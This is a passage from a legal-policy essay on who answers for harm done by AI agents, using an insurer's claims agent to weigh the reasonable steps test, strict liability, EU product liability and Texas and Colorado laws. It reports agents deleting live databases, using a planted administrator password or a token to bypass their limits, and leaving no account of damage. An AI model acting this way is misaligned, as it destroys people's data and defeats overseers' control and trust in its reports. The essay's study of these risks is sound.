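In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) list 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which did real harm. They warn that such counts cannot give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. Their employer also sells security products for agents. Public reports probably favour dramatic failures. An engineer notices a missing database within minutes, but if a family accepts the wrong refusal of a claim, the error never appears in a registry. The incidents are therefore good evidence for limiting what an agent can access, but little evidence of how to catch bad decisions on claims.

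Publicly reported incidents affect what a manager should foresee. By April 2026, the Replit deletion had been public for nine months. A manager who then gave an agent unrestricted access to live data could hardly call an accidental deletion unimaginable.

### The steps in order of time

The manager's steps fall into four periods. The list below for the claims agent is an inference from the law, the priced example and these incidents. No regulator has approved it.

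| When | Steps |
|---|---|
| Before release | Record where the agent will work and who answers for it. Test it on old claims. Limit its payments and access. Keep test systems away from live ones. Check that staff can stop the agent and restore the data. |
| In operation | Send the riskiest claims to experts and vulnerable customers to a person. Read daily reports on outcomes. Check that the reviewers catch mistakes. |
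| After a warning | Stop the agent, or the part of its work in doubt, before investigating. Find and repay affected customers. Write down what people decided and why. |
| After a change | Repeat the tests before the agent resumes work. Review its limits and access. Record who approved the new version. |

For each limit, the manager should ask what harm the agent could still do without breaking it. Kaya and colleagues gave small AI models routine tasks on several kinds of database, with full permissions and with restricted ones. On Valkey, the restrictions cut the number of trials in which agents destroyed original records from 48 to none, because nearly all the losses had come from a command they removed. On PostgreSQL, agents destroyed original records in 21 out of 432 trials either way, because they could still delete or alter individual records. In a few trials, an agent found an administrator's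 password that the researchers had planted and used it to bypass its limits, much as the PocketOS agent used the token.

Backups did better in separate tests without an AI model, in which the researchers ran a fixed set of mistakes on four databases. The basic backup that each supplier recommends recovered all the protected records, but the researchers had made the backups immediately beforehand and checked that they worked. Grigorev had assumed that his backups would survive, and he now restores a copy every day to check that it works.

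Instructions can't replace limits on what an agent can do, as the eleven warnings to Replit's agent showed, but a specific instruction can help. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, a warning that named the danger and its consequence reduced harm for all five models, in one case to 2%. The insurer could remind its agent that a plumber's "old stain" may have nothing to do with the new leak. Whoever writes such a warning has to know about the problem first, and expert review is one way to find it.

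Kaya and colleagues' trials give another reason not to base the daily reports on the agent's own account. In at least 20% of the trials where agents did damage, they left no usable account of it, mostly because they ran out of turns before reporting.

In the replicated incidents, the models did no harm when a user had to confirm their actions. But the user was simulated, approved only what the task required, and never got tired, so the result is weak evidence of how a person asked to approve 270 claims a day would perform.

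When Grigorev saw a list of new systems that made no sense, he rightly stopped the agent and asked why. His mistake was to let the same agent clean up, with the same powers, before he had finished sorting out the cause. A claims manager who finds a run of wrong refusals should likewise not ask the agent to reassess them until somebody knows why it refused them. Until then, handlers can decide the doubtful claims and the agent can continue with the rest.

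A manager who retests the agent only when the supplier announces a new model would miss changes like the new laptop that caught Grigorev out. The insurer should also rerun the tests when somebody rewrites the agent's instructions, raises its payment limit, or connects it to a new claims system.

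## Is a reasonable steps test the right rule for AI agents?

Shah tested his agent, limited it and had experts review the riskiest claims, so he would probably satisfy the FCA. His agent would still fail about 1,000 customers a year. The reasonable steps test doesn't help those customers, because it is meant to decide whether a responsible person is at fault. Legislatures could use other rules, and some already do.

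### Paying for harm regardless of care

Under strict liability, whoever made or used the agent pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. One argument for this rule is that it is fair, because the business profits from the agent and can spread the losses through its prices. Another, made by the economist Steven Shavell in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), is that a business that pays only when it is careless will take sensible precautions but ignore the remaining harm, because somebody else bears it. It may therefore carry on an activity that does more harm than good.

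Shah's 1,000 failures each cause £400 of harm, or £4 for each of the 100,000 claims. Suppose the agent, with its precautions, costs the insurer £3 a claim less than human handlers, who would make no serious mistakes. If the insurer is liable only for carelessness, using the agent saves it £3 a claim while its customers lose £4. Strict liability would make the insurer pay the £4, so it would keep using human handlers until the agent improved.

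Strict liability that covers only AI agents can keep a worse human process in place. If mistakes by an insurer's claims handlers cost customers £2 a claim and an agent's failures cost them £4, the agent adds £2 of harm. It is worth using if it also saves £3 a claim. But the insurer might still reject it if it had to pay for every failure by the agent and only for careless mistakes by its handlers.

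The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), treats software, including AI, as a product. It requires EU countries to put a form of strict liability for software into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers damage to natural persons, so companies cannot claim, and it applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

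The manufacturer, rather than the deployer, normally pays. For the claims agent, the manufacturer could be the supplier or the developer of its model. The insurer would be liable as a manufacturer only if it had substantially modified the agent outside the original manufacturer's control.

Mondaq's *Defective by Design* notes that claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Manufacturers hold most of the evidence, so the Directive helps claimants in stages:

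1. The claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence.
3. If the manufacturer withholds it, the court must presume that the product was defective.
4. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

Even if a developer discloses everything, the claimant may still be unable to explain what a language model did. Under a separate presumption in the Directive, the court must presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption too.

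The Directive leaves some room for arguments about care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a dispute over what they can expect may closely resemble a dispute over adequate testing. The manufacturer is also not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has opted out of this defence. But the manufacturer remains responsible for defects in updates under its control, which is important for a model that changes every week.

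The Directive's largest gap is in the kinds of harm it covers. It compensates people for death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not for financial loss, discrimination, or a breach of privacy alone. The customers in the water-damage case, who lost money, would get nothing under it, even in an EU country. A policyholder who got an electric shock after following the agent's advice could sue, but the supplier might argue that the agent had only given bad information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to help people sue over carelessness with AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

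### Treating the deployer as an employer

A legislature could make the deployer liable for its agent as an employer is liable for its staff. An insurer could then no longer reduce its liability by replacing claims handlers with software. The rule also suits how firms use agents, because the deployer chooses the agent's work, sets its limits and can stop it. A victim would not have to work out which of several technology companies was at fault.

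Because software cannot commit a legal wrong, the new law would have to compare the agent with a person. If a human handler would have been careless to tell a customer that it was safe to turn the electricity back on, the insurer would pay when its agent gave the same advice. The insurer's testing and supervision of the agent would be irrelevant.

Courts would therefore still have to judge care, but they would judge the agent's action instead of the deployer's precautions. This is usually easier for a victim, who knows what the agent told them but not how the insurer tested it. Judging the action is harder when no person could have done it, such as sending 40,000 messages in an hour. The rule might also have to cover only businesses, because a householder whose agent books a plumber has much less control and insurance than a company.

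### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

A safe harbour protects a defendant who has followed a named standard. Under a good one, a small firm knows in advance what to do and is rewarded for doing it. A deployer with three claims handlers might find this much more useful than a duty to be reasonable.

Lawyers often cite Texas as an example. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 2026, includes a defence tied to a generative AI risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. A defendant who substantially complies with that framework, or another recognised one, is not liable for a violation it discovers through its own internal review. Compliance therefore does not protect a firm that never looks for violations. A firm that discovers a violation through testing or feedback from others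 has a defence even if it follows no framework.

The Texas Legislature also created a rebuttable presumption that a person used reasonable care "as required under this chapter". This seems to add little, because most of the chapter's prohibitions concern intent. For example, a company may not deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a worse result for one group does not by itself prove that intent. Only the state can enforce the chapter, and it must first allow 60 days to fix a violation. The law would do almost nothing about an agent that accidentally misread plumbers' reports.

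Colorado came closer to a reasonable steps test with an Act that required deployers of high-risk AI to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). Deployers would have needed a risk management programme, yearly impact assessments and a new assessment within 90 days of a substantial modification. In any action by the state's attorney general, the court would have presumed that a complying deployer had used reasonable care.

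Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law* called provisions like this one "strong safe harbors". But the presumption was partly circular, because to earn it a deployer had to comply with a section that itself required reasonable care. The risk programme also had to be "reasonable" given the deployer's size, the system's uses, and NIST's general AI framework or an equivalent such as the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. A deployer that used the standard could therefore still have had to argue that it had done enough.

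No court ever applied Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state postponed the Act from February to 30 June 2026. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement. Morrison Foerster (2026) confirms that the 2024 Act will therefore never take effect.

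Colorado's new AI law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. The law also has no safe harbour. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) states that compliance is no defence under any other law.

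### Detailed rules

Colorado has in effect moved from a general standard to specific duties. After an automated system contributes to a decision against somebody, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language. The person can ask for a human review, which the deployer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision. They must also consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output. Deployers must keep records for three years, and developers must tell deployers about material updates.

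These duties would settle several of the claims manager's questions, including whether a handler may rely on the agent's summary. The Colorado General Assembly's legislation covers decisions on insurance claims, but treats insurers subject to the state's separate rules on algorithms as already compliant.

Rules like these, and those for trading algorithms, have two advantages over a reasonable steps test. A manager knows the duties in advance, and a regulator can enforce them before anybody suffers harm. But a legislature can write a good rule only for a failure it has foreseen. TheCityUK's *FCA Review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, a financial industry body's evidence to the Mills Review, argues that rigid rules about a particular technology could quickly become outdated and deter investment. The industry benefits from lighter regulation, but its point about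 outdated rules is fair. For example, a rule written in 2023 about checking a chatbot's answers would not have covered an agent that makes payments.

| Rule | What the parties argue about | If a careful deployer's agent still harms a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable steps | What the responsible person did | This rule provides no compensation |
| EU product liability | Whether the agent was defective | The manufacturer pays for a defect, but not for purely financial loss |
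| Employer-style liability | Whether a person who acted the same way would have been careless | The deployer pays if so |
| Safe harbour | Whether the deployer met the named standard | The deployer is usually protected |
| Detailed rules | Whether the deployer followed each rule | It depends on whether the rules provide for compensation |

### Objections to reasonable steps

As the table shows, the most obvious complaint about the test is that a careful deployer's victims go uncompensated. The complaint is weak for an insurer's own customers, who can claim under their policies or go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The Ombudsman can order whatever payment is fair and reasonable without finding any manager at fault. The complaint is much stronger for people who have no contract with the insurer. If the claims agent delays an urgent repair and water ruins the flat below, the neighbour may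 have to prove that somebody was careless.

Critics also expect the test to produce paperwork. A manager who fears an investigation has good reason to commission policies, assessments and sign-offs, whether or not they improve the agent. The courts in Gibson's case said that documents do not prove that anyone follows them. But investigations of individual managers are rare, and most managers will never have a judge examine their files, so they may well prepare whatever their lawyers recommend. A regulator could discourage this by asking to see corrected mistakes before it asks for policies.

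A reasonableness test can also end up approving whatever most firms do. Judges refused to let common practice decide what was reasonable in *The T.J. Hooper* and again in Gibson's case. The lawyers who declined to bring a case over RBS were more cautious, and a standard that regulators hesitate to enforce may follow custom in practice. Official examples help, but they can become a new custom. Some of TheCityUK's members asked the FCA for non-binding examples, while others feared that these would become checklists.

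Managers also complain that the test blames them for systems they cannot understand. According to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), some in the industry called this "unduly burdensome". The FCA holds that senior managers can reasonably be expected to understand systems they knowingly deploy, and that lack of understanding is no defence. HCR Law suggests a middle position, in which a manager can know enough to use a model safely without knowing how it calculates its answers. That fits the *Healey* case, where directors had to understand their company's debts but did not have to be accountants. The claims manager can find out how often the agent wrongly refuses burst-pipe claims, and needs that figure more than a diagram of the model.

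The complaint is harder to answer when a supplier refuses to provide information. TheCityUK says firms may have little leverage over large technology companies and wants supervisors to take this into account. The test can do so because it requires only what is reasonable in the manager's position. But although weak bargaining power is an excuse for not obtaining the developer's records, it does not explain why the manager gave the power to refuse claims to a system that nobody could check.

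The last objection is that fear of personal liability will stop firms from using agents that would help their customers. A manager gains little when a good agent gives customers faster decisions, but could lose their career if the agent fails. HCR Law reads the Treasury Committee's report as showing that firms are uncertain about their duties, and warns of a chilling effect on adoption. Firms made a similar point when they asked the Mills Review for clearer guidance. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry feared Colorado's 2024 Act would lead companies to avoid the state.

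All this evidence is what firms said while trying to influence the rules. Many firms were already piloting or deploying agents under the existing test, and no contributor to the Review asked to change who is accountable. The test is also meant to deter some decisions, such as a manager's decision to launch an agent that nobody has tested.

Uncertainty may do more damage by changing how firms use agents. A&O Shearman highlights the Review's warning that if firms cannot tell who would pay for the mistakes of an agent acting for a customer, they will probably make the customer confirm every step. Customers would then face a stream of approval requests, which people tend to stop reading. A clear rule about who pays would give firms less reason to demand these confirmations, and it would not lower the standard for managers.

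TheCityUK asks supervisors to tolerate some errors, since no AI model will be free of them. Unlike strict liability, the reasonable steps test already allows for some errors.

### When reasonable care means not using the agent

Suppose nobody can supervise an agent well enough. It acts too fast for humans to approve each action, its mistakes look like correct decisions, and reviewers checking a sample of its decisions would find the mistakes only after serious harm. A reasonable steps test might then seem useless, because the manager could take every available step and still have no real control over the agent.

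Leaving the agent switched off is also an available step. Section 66A does not limit the steps a manager might have to take to avoid a breach, and Hand's formula can include this one. Shah's precautions cost £420,000 a year, and the remaining failures do £400,000 of harm, for a total of £820,000. If the agent's benefits over human handlers, including any mistakes it avoids, are worth less than that, a reasonable insurer would keep the handlers. An agent with poor oversight could still be worth using if the people it replaced did more harm.

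Judges have long accepted that an activity can be too dangerous to carry on. In *Bolton v Stone*, the cricket club escaped liability because the risk was so small. But Lord Reid said that if nobody could play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it "should not be played there at all". He would not have considered how difficult the precautions were, so his test is stricter than Hand's.

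Two years later, in *Latimer v AEC Ltd* (1953), the House of Lords considered whether a factory should have closed after a flood left its floor slippery. The owners had spread all the sawdust they had, but a worker slipped on an uncovered patch. The judges held that the danger was not serious enough for a reasonable employer to have shut the factory. They treated closure as a real option, and whether it was required depended on the size of the risk.

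Courts and regulators have also stopped organisations from using automated systems, mostly because nobody had checked them properly. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that a police force had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had never satisfied itself that the software was free of bias by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to release details of its training data. The court found this understandable but held that the police still had to meet their own duty. The force later resumed using the technology.

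The US Federal Trade Commission went further in a 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. It alleged that Rite Aid's facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and that the company had not tested the system's accuracy or monitored its errors. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. It also required the company to stop using any similar system whose risks it could not control. Rite Aid disputed the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

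In the same year, California's motor vehicle department suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The department used a statutory power to stop vehicles it considered unsafe, so it did not have to prove that any manager had been careless.

None of these decisions held an individual personally at fault for deploying a system that nobody could have supervised adequately, so the FCA would be making a new argument if it brought such a case against a senior manager. Mills gives that argument some support. He doubts how far autonomy will go, and A&O Shearman quotes his view that full autonomy "seems unlikely to sit well with the current regulatory framework".

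The FCA would have a stronger case if the manager could have let the agent make fewer decisions alone. For example, the water-damage agent could have paid valid claims by itself and sent every proposed refusal to one or two handlers. A manager who had this option could not plausibly argue that the only alternative to an unsupervised agent was no agent.

### Separating compensation from blame

For self-driving vehicles, Britain already combines strict compensation with rules about fault. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim, who does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

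The same arrangement could work for AI agents. A deployer would pay for defined kinds of harm and recover a share from its supplier if the supplier was at fault. A regulator would separately apply the reasonable steps test to the manager. If water ruined the neighbour's flat, the deployer would pay the neighbour without waiting for the regulator's investigation, even if the regulator later cleared the manager.

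Colorado's new law offers a useful model for the second stage, although it applies only to discrimination claims. Courts must divide liability among developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The law also voids most contract terms that would shift the cost of one company's own discrimination to the other. Without such a rule, a large developer could use its standard terms to make small deployers pay for its mistakes.

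Strict liability should apply only to the firm, not to its managers. A personal penalty for every harmful error would punish managers for bad luck, as the FSA's chairman warned after the collapse of RBS, and would give them a reason to reject agents that make fewer mistakes than people. Detailed rules can cover matters that hardly vary between firms, such as keeping logs and giving notice of updates. Following a recognised framework can count as evidence of care without giving the firm immunity.

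Compensation cannot replace the reasonable steps test for managers, because it depends on victims knowing that they have a claim. A family that accepts a wrong refusal will not sue, however strict the insurer's liability is. The insurer might save money by not looking for such families. These families are likely to be paid only if somebody rereads the refusals, and the test gives the claims manager a personal reason to have this done.
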